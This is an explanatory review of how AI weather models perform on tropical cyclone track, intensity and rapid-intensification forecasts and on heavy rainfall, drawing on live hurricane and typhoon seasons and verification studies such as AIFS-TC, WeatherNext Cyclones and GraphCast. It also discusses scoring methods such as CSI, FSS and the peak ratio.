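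The records of wind extent also have gaps. If a storm's maximum wind is 54 knots, the extent of its 64-knot winds must be zero, but the archive often leaves the entry blank. The researchers ran the evaluation once with these blanks counted as zero and once with only storms above the threshold. WeatherNext Cyclones did better in both evaluations, except at one lead time in the second.

The third referee also asked about the quality of the records outside the American basins. The model learns from the values that American agencies assign to all storms worldwide, including typhoons, because these agencies all use one-minute winds. This makes the data consistent, but the values are based on weaker observations in some oceans.

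The researchers toned down some of their wording, and now write that the model "addresses" a long-standing challenge instead of overcoming it, and that it infers the properties of the core instead of simulating them. They kept the phrase "most skillful", which the first referee had questioned, arguing that the model was ahead on tracks, strength, wind extent and rapid intensification. The first referee was satisfied in the second round. The third referee was not fully satisfied, and repeated a warning that the paper could make cyclone forecasting look like a solved problem and discourage other research.

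### A correction for AIFS

The first referee asked why Google did not simply run a strong global model and then estimate the storm's strength in a separate step. Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) did this in *AIFS-TC*, using ECMWF's single-forecast AIFS, which is free to use.

Their system takes a finished AIFS forecast and finds the storm in it. It then cuts out the wind, temperature, humidity and pressure-level heights around the storm, and calculates 112 quantities from the forecast and the latest official data on the storm. Two kinds of model estimate how wrong AIFS is likely to be. The first is a large set of decision trees, which split cases again and again by simple yes-or-no questions about the 112 quantities. The second is a neural network that also looks at the maps around the storm. The corrected wind is

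v = v(AIFS) + 0.6 × (correction from the trees) + 0.4 × (correction from the network)

A separate pair of models does the same for central pressure. Allen and colleagues trained the system on cyclones from 2016 to 2024 and tested it on those from 2025. Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 designed, trained and tested it in a few hours, following a small number of instructions from one scientist, who then checked the results.

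The table gives the average error, in knots, of maximum wind forecasts in 2025 over lead times from 12 hours to seven days. WeatherNext Cyclones ran live that year under the name FNV3, according to Hugging Face's *WeatherNext Cyclones*.

| Storms | AIFS | AIFS-TC | WeatherNext Cyclones | Official US forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All oceans | 28.9 | 10.8 | 10.2 | not available |
| Western Pacific | 22.4 | 9.8 | 9.0 | not available |
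| North Atlantic and eastern Pacific | 35.3 | 11.0 | 10.7 | 10.7 |

The uncorrected AIFS almost always forecast winds that were too weak, with a bias (mean signed error) of −28.8 knots, or about −53 km/h. The correction reduced the bias to −1.9 knots, compared with −4.2 knots for WeatherNext Cyclones. It improved pressure forecasts less, reducing the average error from 11.6 to 7.9 hPa, as one would expect if a coarse grid degrades pressure less than wind.

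None of the differences in average wind error between AIFS-TC, WeatherNext Cyclones and the official American forecasts was statistically significant. The official forecasts were at a slight disadvantage because forecasters must issue them before the newest global models are ready. Results varied between storms. Typhoon Fung-Wong peaked near 115 knots, and AIFS-TC followed its rise and fall almost exactly, while WeatherNext Cyclones overshot by about 25 knots. AIFS-TC also captured the slow weakening of Typhoon Ragasa better. The uncorrected AIFS never forecast that either storm would become a typhoon.

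AIFS-TC only partly answers the referee's question. A separate correction can forecast strength as well as a model that Google built specially for cyclones, with far less work. But it gives only the maximum wind and central pressure, without probabilities or how far the winds extend. It also does not change the AIFS track, whereas Google found that joint training improved tracks.

The Southern Hemisphere was a weak point for both systems. AIFS-TC was still 9.7 knots too low there on average, and WeatherNext Cyclones 11.0.

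### Rapid intensification

The hardest storms to forecast are those whose maximum wind rises by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. Such a rise occurs in only about one in twenty 24-hour periods of a cyclone's life, according to Gomez and colleagues, but the most destructive storms often go through one. This rapid strengthening depends on how the surrounding weather and the small-scale air movements in the storm's core affect each other.

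In the 2023 tests by Gomez and colleagues, most models had little or no skill at predicting rapid intensification. Google's cyclone model and a corrected version of Pangu-Weather did best. The corrected version had an unfair advantage because it started from ERA5. Its set-up also skipped times when a storm was dying out, which left fewer chances for false alarms.

Allen and colleagues found that the uncorrected AIFS had an average wind error of 71.1 knots during rapid intensification in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific in 2025. The corrected version, AIFS-TC, had an error of 20.9 knots, compared with 23.8 for WeatherNext Cyclones and 20.1 for the official forecasts. In ECMWF's own account, *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) give the corrected error as about 23 knots. The number of cases was small, and the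 plausible range for AIFS-TC is about 15 to 29 knots, so AIFS-TC, WeatherNext Cyclones and the official forecasts cannot be ranked.

All three were also about 20 knots too low on average. Part of this error may come from timing. If a storm strengthens steadily from 70 to 115 knots in a day and the forecast has the same rise 12 hours late, the forecast is about 22 knots too low at the end of the day.

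An ensemble can help with uncertain timing because it gives a probability instead of one number. Google's researchers calculate the share of members that predict rapid intensification, and a forecaster can decide how large that share must be before issuing a warning. A lower threshold catches more of these storms but causes more false alarms. An outcome with a 1% chance will often not appear in any of 50 members, which is one reason Google DeepMind now runs 1,000.

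ECMWF is developing AIFS-TC in the same direction. In July 2026 a prototype corrected the single AIFS forecast and the members of the AIFS ensemble for Hurricane Fausto in the eastern Pacific. According to Maier-Gerber and colleagues, the correction does not yet use satellite images, satellite measurements of wind over the sea or the heat stored in the upper ocean. All three contain information about a storm's strength, and adding them could help most with storms that intensify fastest.

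## AI models in live typhoon and hurricane seasons

Researchers test most AI models on past storms, whose outcomes they already know. Even careful teams can benefit from hindsight, for example by choosing a tracking program that happens to suit the test storms. Some tests also start from ERA5, which contains observations that no forecaster had at the time. A live season is a harder test because nobody can adjust a forecast once the storm has passed, and forecasts must arrive in time for the people who issue warnings to use them.

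The US National Hurricane Center runs one of the most thorough live comparisons. Every six hours it forecasts the position and maximum wind of each active storm in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific, at eight lead times from 12 hours to five days. After the season it scores these official forecasts and the models against the best tracks. Cangialosi and colleagues compare models on the same set of forecast cases, so a model cannot rank higher because it lacks forecasts for the difficult ones. The center's forecasters first used AI models in real time in the 2025 season.

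### Forecasts that arrive too late

A forecast cycle that begins at 12:00 universal time ends at 15:00, when the center publishes its official forecast. The GFS, the main American global numerical model, does not finish its 12:00 run until about 16:00, so forecasters adjust the previous run, from 06:00. A program smooths the forecast track and moves it to start from the storm's observed position at 12:00. If the 06:00 run placed the storm 40 km too far west at that time, for example, the program moves the track 40 km east. It also adjusts the forecast strength to match the observed strength.

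The shifted forecast comes from an earlier run than its label indicates. The 72-hour forecast in the 12:00 cycle was the 78-hour forecast of the 06:00 run. If the 06:00 run is not ready either, the program can use the 00:00 run, and the center's scores do not distinguish between the two.

AI models remove only part of this delay. WeatherNext Cyclones, Google DeepMind's cyclone model, calculates a forecast very quickly, but it starts from an ECMWF analysis, which appears about six hours after the time it describes. Even an instant model would therefore have to use the 06:00 analysis for the 12:00 cycle. A fast model still helps because its forecast from 06:00 is ready well before 15:00, when a slower model may still be running. To save more time, developers have to shorten the wait for the analysis, as Google is trying to do with the hourly satellite images in WeatherNext 3.

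AI models are also fast enough to make very large ensembles practical. The center's wind probability forecasts now use 1,000 simulated storm scenarios. Google and the US weather agency NOAA are experimenting with 1,000 AI forecasts for the same purpose, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry.

### The 2025 season

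The table gives average track errors in kilometres. For the "corrected consensus", the center blends several models, weighting them by past performance and correcting for their usual errors.

| Forecast | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 96 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atlantic** | | | | | |
| Official | 58 | 91 | 151 | 211 | 312 |
| WeatherNext Cyclones | 49 | 77 | 123 | 207 | 321 |
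| Corrected consensus | 58 | 97 | 162 | 219 | 301 |
| ECMWF numerical model | 70 | 121 | 190 | 234 | 323 |
| **Eastern Pacific** | | | | | |
| Official | 51 | 76 | 97 | 144 | 207 |
| WeatherNext Cyclones | 51 | 72 | 84 | 105 | 162 |
| Corrected consensus | 49 | 80 | 106 | 151 | 225 |
| ECMWF numerical model | 65 | 100 | 131 | 185 | 252 |

In the Atlantic, the errors of Google's model were 15% to 18% smaller than those of the official forecasts from 24 to 72 hours, though Cangialosi and colleagues describe its advantage there as slight. That advantage had gone by day five. In the eastern Pacific, the two were about level for the first day and a half, but the errors of Google's model were 27% smaller at four days and 22% smaller at five. The official forecasts for the eastern Pacific were the most accurate on record there at every lead time from 24 hours to five days, though the storms were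 also somewhat easier to predict than usual.

Google's model was not available early in the season, so the comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific. The five-day figures come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, many of them for the same few storms. Forecasters could also see the model's output before they decided on a track, so the official forecasts are not independent of it.

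Google's advantage was smaller in forecasts of storm strength. The next table gives the average error in maximum wind, in knots, with one version of HAFS, the American hurricane model, for comparison.

| Forecast | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atlantic** | | | | |
| Official | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 20.4 |
| WeatherNext Cyclones | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 21.9 |
| HAFS | 10.7 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 21.8 |
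| **Eastern Pacific** | | | | |
| Official | 7.9 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| WeatherNext Cyclones | 8.6 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 16.7 |
| HAFS | 10.6 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 12.0 |

In the Atlantic, Google's model was about as good as the official forecast and better than HAFS at most lead times. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was better than Google's model at every lead time. Google's was the best individual model there at lead times up to two days, and the regional hurricane models were better after that. ECMWF's numerical model had larger errors than the simple statistical baseline at every lead time in the eastern Pacific and up to 60 hours ahead in the Atlantic. ECMWF's AIFS forecast winds that were far too weak that year, but its tracks were more accurate than those in the official forecasts, according to Local 10.

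The Atlantic season was unusually hard to forecast. Three hurricanes reached Category 5, and about 10% of the forecasts involved rapid intensification. At lead times of 60 hours or more, errors in the official wind forecasts were 40% to 50% larger than their average over the previous five years.

For rapid intensification itself, the center uses the critical success index:

CSI = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

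If a model correctly predicts 6 of 10 rapid intensifications and also predicts 5 that do not happen, its index is 6 / (6 + 4 + 5) = 0.4. The formula leaves out the many days when rapid intensification was neither predicted nor observed, since these would make any model look good. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts had a higher index than the models in both oceans. Most of that period predates Google's model, but the center's slides, *What the Models Are Telling Us*, report that the official forecasts also beat nearly all the models on the Atlantic cases of 2025.

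In 2025, Google's ensemble did best at estimating the probability of rapid intensification two to three days ahead but struggled at shorter lead times, according to scores by NOAA's Mark DeMaria that Local 10 published. One likely reason is that the next day's strengthening depends heavily on the current state of the storm's core, which aircraft and satellites observe in far more detail than a global analysis represents. Google also changed its tracking program in September 2025, which may have affected the scores.

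### Hurricane Melissa

Melissa struck western Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with winds of 160 knots (about 296 km/h), equalling the Atlantic record for wind speed at landfall. It killed 93 people across the Caribbean, according to preliminary figures in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, a presentation by Reinhart, a senior forecaster at the center.

By 13 October, models had been showing a possible storm in the area for many days, which made the signal hard to take seriously until about the 17th, according to The Eyewall's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season in review*. The center issued its first forecast for Melissa on 21 October. The winds steering the storm were weak, the models disagreed widely about its track, and nobody knew how soon it would strengthen. A storm that stays weak and shallow can follow different winds from one that grows tall, so the uncertainty about strength added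 to the uncertainty about the track.

On 23 October, five days before landfall, Melissa was a tropical storm with winds of 40 knots. The forecasters predicted that it would strengthen rapidly and cross western Jamaica with winds of 125 knots, as a Category 4 hurricane. The next day's forecast of the storm's position at landfall was off by only 11 nautical miles (20 km). Nearly three days before landfall, the center warned that Melissa would arrive as a Category 5 hurricane.

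The GFS repeatedly predicted that Melissa would turn out to sea before reaching Jamaica. Its average five-day error was over 500 miles (800 km), according to Lowry, quoted in Gizmodo's *This AI Aced Hurricane Season in 2025*. Melissa alone raised the GFS's Atlantic track errors for the season by 20% to 30% at lead times of four to seven days.

In Reinhart's figures, Google's model had track errors equal to or slightly smaller than those of the official forecasts, and considerably smaller than those of every other individual model. The official forecasts of strength were more accurate than every model's up to four days ahead. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett, then the center's science and operations officer, says that the AI models settled "very early" on Melissa's likely track and strength and were a valuable addition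 to the numerical models. He adds that traditional models did better on other storms.

During Melissa, an AI model helped the forecasters choose between widely differing tracks, but they still improved on its prediction of the storm's strength, the most dangerous part of the forecast. Melissa also weighs heavily in the season's averages because it lasted about ten days, long enough for some 20 five-day forecasts, which could be a third of all the Atlantic cases at that lead time.

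### The 2026 season and the value of a steady forecast

Google's model widened its lead in track forecasting in 2026. For storms in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September, its five-day track errors were as much as 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center, compiled the figures, which appear in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Google's model was about as accurate as the official forecast at predicting storm strength, but the corrected consensus was more accurate than both.

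Most of this evidence comes from the Pacific, where Google's model was already strongest at long lead times in 2025. The Atlantic had no hurricane until 7 October and only one all season, plus nine weaker named storms, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms, ten of which became hurricanes, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026). In preliminary figures from mid-October, Google's model was still ahead of the official track forecast in both oceans. The National Hurricane Center published its full verification of 2025 in March 2026, so the official 2026 figures will probably appear in spring 2027.

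Average error does not measure how much a forecast changes from one cycle to the next. These changes matter because moving hospital patients or evacuating a coast takes days. If the predicted landfall swings between two regions every six hours, officials may order an unnecessary evacuation or wait too long for the forecast to settle. From 2023 to 2025, the official four- and five-day Atlantic track forecasts changed less between cycles than those of the GFS, ECMWF's numerical model and the corrected consensus.

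Hurricane Lowell passed close to the Hawaiian islands of Kauai and Niihau in early September 2026. In the last three days before its closest approach, its track shifted well to the east, which suddenly put the islands at risk of a direct hit. Google's model had a much smaller average track error for Lowell than any other forecast, but its predicted position for the time of closest approach jumped back and forth before settling on the eastward trend. The official forecast moved steadily east, and Franklin judged that it found the right track sooner. Both findings can be true because the average error covers Lowell's whole life and all lead times, whereas people on Kauai needed to know where it would be at one particular time.

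The center's forecasters knowingly give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts steady. When the models shift, they usually move the official track part of the way and wait to see whether the change lasts. Some of the gap between the official forecasts and Google's therefore comes from this choice rather than a lack of skill. The caution helps with a storm like Lowell, but when the models shift once and are right, it makes the official track slower to correct.

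Hurricane Isaias, the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026, was a case of the second kind. On 7 October the National Hurricane Center moved its forecast track east, but the track was still west of both Google's and the corrected consensus, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). Two days later Isaias made landfall as a Category 2 hurricane near Destin, in the Florida Panhandle. Several numerical models had first forecast a track towards Louisiana, whereas Google's model had predicted the western Panhandle from the start, as Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*.

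HurriLab, a company that Hogsett founded after leaving the center, scored the ensembles on Isaias. It used the energy score, which works like the CRPS but with distances on a map:

ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

Here y is the storm's true position, and X and X′ are the positions in two randomly chosen ensemble members. Google's ensembles had the best scores at every lead time. The AI ensembles of ECMWF and NOAA came next, and their numerical ensembles were far behind, with track errors more than double the five-year average. According to Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, the numerical ensembles also predicted landfall at least a day late. Google's model again forecast strength less well than track. Michael Brennan, the center's director, told Meszaros that it had forecast Isaias's strength less well than the center's own blend of models.

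### Typhoons in the western Pacific

No single centre scores every model on western Pacific typhoons as the American centre does for storms in its two oceans. The closest equivalent comes from the Typhoon Committee, through which Asian and Pacific weather services cooperate under the UN. For the committee's *Promoting Technical Exchange of AI Applications in Tropical Cyclone Analysis and Forecasting*, services in China, Hong Kong, Japan and South Korea submitted 19 sets of AI forecasts for the typhoons of 2024, and the Korean service scored them against the Japanese best tracks.

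The Hong Kong Observatory made the fairest comparison between models. It ran four of them in real time, started each from the same ECMWF analyses, and tracked the storms with the same program.

| Model | Track error, 24 hours | Track error, 72 hours | Track error, 120 hours | Wind bias, 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | 54 km | 114 km | 315 km | −26 knots |
| FuXi | 54 km | 121 km | 293 km | −28 knots |
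| GraphCast | 49 km | 127 km | 370 km | −28 knots |
| FengWu | 52 km | 130 km | 343 km | −30 knots |

The order of the models changes with the lead time, and the differences between them are small compared with the effect of the starting data. The Korean service ran Pangu-Weather from three different analyses. At four days, the average error was 208 km from ECMWF's analysis, 281 km from that of the Unified Model and 320 km from that of Korea's own model. GraphCast's errors, in the same order, were 187, 252 and 265 km. This explains why AIFS looks poor in the committee's ranking, with a five-day error of 479 km. Only Japan submitted it, and Japan started all its AI models from its own analyses. From the same data, GraphCast's error was 364 km and Pangu-Weather's was 553 km.

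Weather services got different results from the same model and the same ECMWF data. Pangu-Weather's four-day error was 162 km in Hong Kong and 208 km in Korea, and most gaps between different models were no larger than this. The committee suggests that differences in data preparation and tracking programs explain the gap. A ranking of AI models from one season is therefore unreliable unless one team ran them all.

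The committee also compared AI forecasts with ECMWF's and Japan's numerical models and with the official forecasts of five agencies, all on the same cases. The AI models had the smallest average track errors, and their advantage grew with lead time. However, the comparison favoured them in two ways. The committee included the official forecasts of all five agencies but only the best AI model from each service, which it could identify only after the season. It also describes no adjustment like the American shift for late models, although an AI forecast labelled 12:00 uses an analysis that appears hours after an official forecast for the same time is due.

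All the AI models forecast winds that were too weak, by 29 knots on average three days ahead. The official forecasts and the numerical models also tended to be too low, but often by less than half as much. The services are trying several remedies:

- China's National Meteorological Center corrects the AI forecasts with a neural network that examines the air around the typhoon. The correction removes the bias and reduces the average wind error by 40%.
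- The Hong Kong Observatory uses AI forecasts to supply the surrounding weather for a detailed regional numerical model. In case studies, this captured the rapid intensification of Super Typhoon Yagi in 2024.
- Both services installed an AI model for predicting rapid intensification in about late May 2026, according to Feng (2026). Its developers said that it had followed Typhoon Jangmi in real time, but gave no scores.

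China's service reports that another of its tools, which uses satellite images to predict rapid intensification over the next 12 hours, is more than 75% accurate. Readers can't tell much about the tool's skill from this figure without the numbers of hits, misses and false alarms. For example, if only one 12-hour period in twenty included rapid intensification, a forecaster who never predicted it would be 95% accurate.

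Japan's weather agency tested the effect of adding AI models to the blend of forecasts it uses for typhoon tracks. For all tropical cyclones in the western North Pacific from 2021 to 2024, it combined four numerical models with AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The mixed blend was more accurate than a blend of the AI models alone. An earlier Japanese study found that Pangu-Weather kept its accuracy on typhoons with unusual tracks, but did not solve the "bust" cases in which many numerical models make large errors at the same time.

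Some AI forecasts also reach forecasters too late because of when they are shared, rather than computing speed. The Typhoon Committee's platform shares AI tracks only after a storm is named, which happens when its winds reach 34 knots. The Philippine weather service starts forecasting earlier, while the system is still an area of low pressure. Its forecasters found that the AI tracks appeared 6 to 18 hours after their own first forecast.

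### One storm or a whole season

The strongest claims for AI models are about single storms. Typhoon Danas, which turned sharply twice near Taiwan in July 2025, is one of the better documented cases. On 30 June, five days before Danas had a name, most AI models predicted that a storm would form and enter the South China Sea, while the numerical models predicted that it would cross the western North Pacific. By 1 July most of the AI models also predicted its right-angled turn towards Taiwan. The numerical models caught up on 2 and 3 July. The AI models gave about one more day of notice, but the Hong Kong Observatory chose the case after the event, and the first AI tracks led to the wrong part of the Chinese coast.

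Typhoon Dolphin brought floods to Shanghai in August 2026. Sun Zhi, the chief technology officer of Techwind, said that FengWu had predicted five days ahead when and where the typhoon would make landfall on the Chinese mainland, to within 30 minutes and 30 km. Techwind develops FengWu's industrial applications, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Sun also acknowledged that AI models still lag behind conventional forecasts in predicting strength, according to AsiaOne's *China bets on AI weather forecasting as extreme weather intensifies* (2026).

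FengWu's average five-day track error in the 2024 season was 330 km, eleven times the error that Sun gave for Dolphin. If errors scatter around the true position in a bell-shaped pattern, equally in all directions, the chance of an error smaller than r, when the average error is m, is

P = 1 − exp(−πr² / 4m²)

With r = 30 km and m = 330 km, the chance is about 0.65%. Real errors include a few very large ones that raise the average, so the true chance is probably somewhat higher. Sun's claim may well be accurate, but a hundred independent forecasts of this quality would have about an even chance of including at least one that close. Services run several AI models on every typhoon of the season, often two to four times a day, so someone can usually point to a near-perfect forecast afterwards.

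The claim about Isaias is easier to believe. Lowry reports that Google's model predicted the time of landfall three days ahead to within a few hours. The model's average three-day error in the Atlantic in 2025 was 123 km, which a storm moving at 20 km/h covers in about six hours. The Isaias forecast was therefore only a little better than usual for the model.

KION reports that Hogsett and Google DeepMind have both warned against judging a model by one storm, even one as well forecast as Melissa. A proper test of FengWu would score its other forecasts of Dolphin, and those of every other typhoon that year, by the same rules. The Typhoon Committee has planned such a comparison for the 2025 typhoons, with lead times of up to ten days.

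## Heavy rainfall

Floods depend on how much rain falls on a particular river basin, which is harder to forecast than a typhoon's track or a heatwave. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025) compared forecasts of several weather variables and found the lowest skill for total rainfall, the next lowest for wind near the ground, and the highest for the height of pressure levels.

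### Why rain is hard to forecast

Air pressure changes gradually over hundreds of kilometres, so one value every 28 km describes it well, but rain can flood one side of a city and leave the other dry. A thunderstorm can also form and dissipate between two six-hour steps of an AI model. Most thunderstorms are too small for the grid of a global numerical model as well, so it has to estimate their rain with parametrisation formulas.

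AI models learn to predict rain mostly from ERA5, whose rainfall is largely calculated by formulas in an older ECMWF model. ERA5 uses no rainfall measurements over India, according to Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025) in *MAUSAM*. A network trained on ERA5 therefore learns to imitate the ECMWF model's rain, including its errors.

Some early AI models do not forecast rain, including Pangu-Weather and the public version of Microsoft's Aurora, as Rehman and Teferle (2026) point out in *Physics vs. AI in Weather Prediction*. FourCastNet used a second network for rain. *A Comparison of AI Weather Prediction and Numerical Weather Prediction Models* describes GraphCast as the first mainstream AI model to predict rain, though GraphCast's developers left rain out of their main comparison with HRES. Neural networks can also forecast negative amounts of rain. ECMWF's developers fixed this in AIFS by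 adding a final layer that keeps rainfall within physical limits, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025).

### The threat score

To score a rain forecast, meteorologists usually choose a threshold, such as 50 mm in 24 hours, and compare the forecast with the reading at each rain gauge. If both exceed the threshold, it is a hit. If only the gauge does, it is a miss, and if only the forecast does, it is a false alarm. The threat score, also called the critical success index, is the number of hits divided by the total number of hits, misses and false alarms.

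Suppose a forecast predicts more than 50 mm of rain at 25 of a country's 500 gauges, and 20 gauges record that much, 15 of them where it was forecast. The forecast has 15 hits, 5 misses and 10 false alarms, so its threat score is 15/(15 + 5 + 10) = 0.5. It predicted heavy rain at 75% of the gauges that recorded it, and 40% of its warnings were false alarms.

Some hits happen by luck. Twenty-five warnings scattered at random over the 500 gauges would produce 25 × 20 / 500 = 1 hit on average. The equitable threat score subtracts these lucky hits from the top and bottom of the fraction, which gives (15 − 1) / (30 − 1) = 0.48.

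The correction can change how a comparison looks. Rehman and Teferle tested three AI models and WRF, a widely used regional numerical model, in and around Luxembourg. The tests covered three periods of about 30 days, each with a serious flood, and used forecasts six hours ahead and a rainfall threshold of 1 mm.

| Model | Rain detected | False alarms among rain forecasts | Threat score | Equitable threat score |
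|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | 77% | 58% | 0.370 | 0.263 |
| GraphCast | 61% | 54% | 0.354 | 0.260 |
| WRF, 12 km grid | 55% | 52% | 0.342 | 0.255 |
| FuXi | 47% | 70% | 0.228 | 0.119 |

AIFS has the best threat score partly because it forecast rain about 1.8 times as often as rain fell, compared with 1.1 times for WRF. The top three models have almost the same equitable score. Scores at a threshold of 1 mm in six hours also don't measure how well a model forecasts rain heavy enough to cause floods. Only WRF reproduced the detailed pattern of the rain in the July 2021 disaster.

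### The double penalty

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) can be lower for a forecast of light, widespread rain than for one that predicts the right amount of heavy rain in slightly the wrong place. For example, a storm might drop 80 mm on the fifth of ten grid squares in a row and nothing on the others. A numerical model that forecasts 80 mm on the sixth square and none elsewhere is wrong by 80 mm on two squares, so its RMSE is √(2 × 80² / 10) = 36 mm. A model that forecasts no rain is wrong on only one square and has an RMSE of 25 mm. A model that forecasts 8 mm on each of the ten squares has the lowest RMSE, 24 mm, although 8 mm of rain would not prompt a flood warning.

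A forecast that has the right storm in slightly the wrong place is penalized twice, once where it put the rain and once where the rain fell. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. The threat score doesn't solve the problem. At a threshold of 50 mm, all three forecasts score zero, so a near miss rates no better than a dry forecast.

One solution is to compare areas instead of single points. The fractions skill score, or FSS, uses the share of squares above the threshold in the neighbourhood of each point:

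FSS = 1 − Σ (F − O)² / (Σ F² + Σ O²)

F is the forecast share and O is the observed share. If each neighbourhood consists of a square and its two neighbours, the displaced storm scores 1 − (2/9) / (6/9) = 0.67. The dry forecast and the 8 mm forecast still score zero.

*Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) shows how much the double penalty matters. It compares GraphCast with HRRR, an American numerical model with a 3 km grid, using 973 forecasts from January 2022 to August 2024 and six-hour rain gauge totals from across the United States. When each model's forecast came from a single grid point, GraphCast had a better threshold-weighted CRPS than HRRR for totals above the local 99th percentile at every lead time up to 48 hours.

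To give HRRR credit for near misses, they then treated the 63 HRRR points around a gauge, which cover about the same area as one GraphCast square, as an ensemble of 63 forecasts. With this method, HRRR was better at short lead times, possibly in part because it starts from radar data, but not at longer ones. At the 99.9th percentile, HRRR was significantly better only six hours ahead, and only with an even larger neighbourhood of points.

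GraphCast also forecast heavy rain far less often than the gauges recorded it. Averaging every 63 HRRR grid points into one value reduced HRRR's heavy rain too, but by much less. The coarse grid therefore explains only part of why GraphCast's rainfall peaks were too low, and smoothing explains much of the rest.

### A test that found peaks 90% too low

Huang, Su and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University tested the AI models GraphCast, FuXi and AIFS on four disasters of 2024, using the American numerical model GFS as the baseline. In *Evaluating the Performance of AI in Crisis Detection*, a paper for the crisis-management conference ISCRAM, they concluded that the AI models underestimate peak rainfall by more than 90% and could give emergency services a false sense of security.

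The main measure in *Evaluating AI Weather Models for Crisis Detection* (Huang, 2026) is the peak ratio, the highest rainfall anywhere in the forecast area divided by the highest in the satellite estimate. A ratio of 1 is ideal. The table gives the ratios for forecasts made three days ahead, taken from the conference slides.

| Event | GFS | Best AI model | Worst AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates and Oman | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
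| Tanzania, Cyclone Hidaya | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Kathmandu, Nepal | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| England and Wales, winter storms | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.58 |

The 90% figure applies to the worst AI model in three of the four events. The best model missed 68% to 88% of the peak rainfall in those three, but only 11% in England and Wales, where the rain was widespread.

Huang's use of six-hour totals probably lowered the ratios. If a storm drops 120 mm within one six-hour period and a model forecasts it three hours late, the forecast has 60 mm in each of two periods and a peak ratio of 0.5. But GFS was also scored on six-hour totals and kept at least 80% of the peak, so timing errors alone cannot explain the gap between GFS and the AI models.

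Grid size alone cannot explain it either, because Huang converted all the forecasts to the same 0.25-degree grid. The models' starting data may have contributed, since all the forecasts began from GFS analyses, which suit GFS better than AI models trained on ECMWF's data.

The peak ratio also favours GFS because it ignores location. A model can have a perfect ratio even if it forecasts the downpour in the wrong valley. Huang measured location separately, but the headline figure excludes it. The forecaster's dilemma also applies, because Huang chose the four events for their severity.

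Huang's result for the Emirates is hard to reconcile with earlier work on the same storm. Sun and colleagues found that GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 mm in 12 hours around Dubai five days ahead, so both models must have forecast at least 25 mm for one of the two six-hour periods. In Huang's test, the best AI model forecast only an eighth of the observed six-hour peak. If that ratio held here, a 28 km grid square must have received at least 200 mm in six hours, but the wettest gauge in the country recorded only 259.5 mm in a whole day. A difference in starting data or processing between the two studies probably made the AI forecasts look worse in Huang's test.

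A South Korean study compared GraphCast with WRF at several grid sizes for the ten wettest days of summer 2020, using 24-hour rainfall totals from 549 gauges. According to Breeze in Busan's *What an Accurate Rainfall Forecast Can Still Miss* (2026), GraphCast matched the overall pattern of rain better than WRF on a similar grid, with a median correlation of about 0.54 against 0.46, but it missed peaks of more than 100 mm on eight of the ten days.

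The researchers traced part of the problem to the Sobaek Mountains in the south of the country, where moist air rises over the slopes and drops extra rain. Gauges there recorded about 20 mm more rain per day than gauges in a comparison region. GraphCast produced only about 8 mm (42%) of this extra rain, while WRF produced between 64% and 88%, even after the researchers converted its finer forecasts to a 27 km grid. GraphCast brought almost as much moisture to the country as WRF did, but its air rose too weakly over the mountains.

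WRF had some advantage because its result was an average of 27 versions, while GraphCast's was a single run. Ten days is also a small sample. Still, with longer accumulation periods and similar grids, the study supports the direction of Huang's result but suggests a shortfall smaller than 90%.

### Larger tests

*A Comparison of AI Weather Prediction and Numerical Weather Prediction Models* compared GraphCast's rainfall forecasts over the United States with those of GFS and ECMWF's numerical model, one to seven days ahead, partly using a national rainfall analysis as the reference. GraphCast had a lower RMSE and usually a better equitable threat score, especially for small amounts. But it forecast intense rain less often than either numerical model. The numerical models' scores also improved more when the scoring allowed for near misses, which suggests that they predicted the amount of rain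 better than GraphCast but its position worse.

*Evaluation of precipitation forecasting base on GraphCast over mainland China* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared GraphCast with ECMWF's forecasts at 2,393 stations, one to three days ahead. GraphCast was more accurate overall and did best in the humid and semi-humid parts of the northeast. This is weak evidence about heavy rain because the main score was RMSE, which rewards smooth forecasts. The version the paper describes also appears to be the operational GraphCast, whose training data included the test years, 2020 and 2021.

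Gupta and colleagues compared forecasts of Indian monsoon rain from GraphCast, AIFS and GenCast with rain gauge measurements. One day ahead, all three forecast total national rainfall well, with a slight overestimate. They predicted too much weak rain and too little moderate and strong rain, and all missed an extreme fall in Kerala in late July 2022. GraphCast had the smallest average errors one day ahead in 2024, but it clearly underestimated the heaviest falls in all four regions studied. AIFS came closest to the gauges for those falls.

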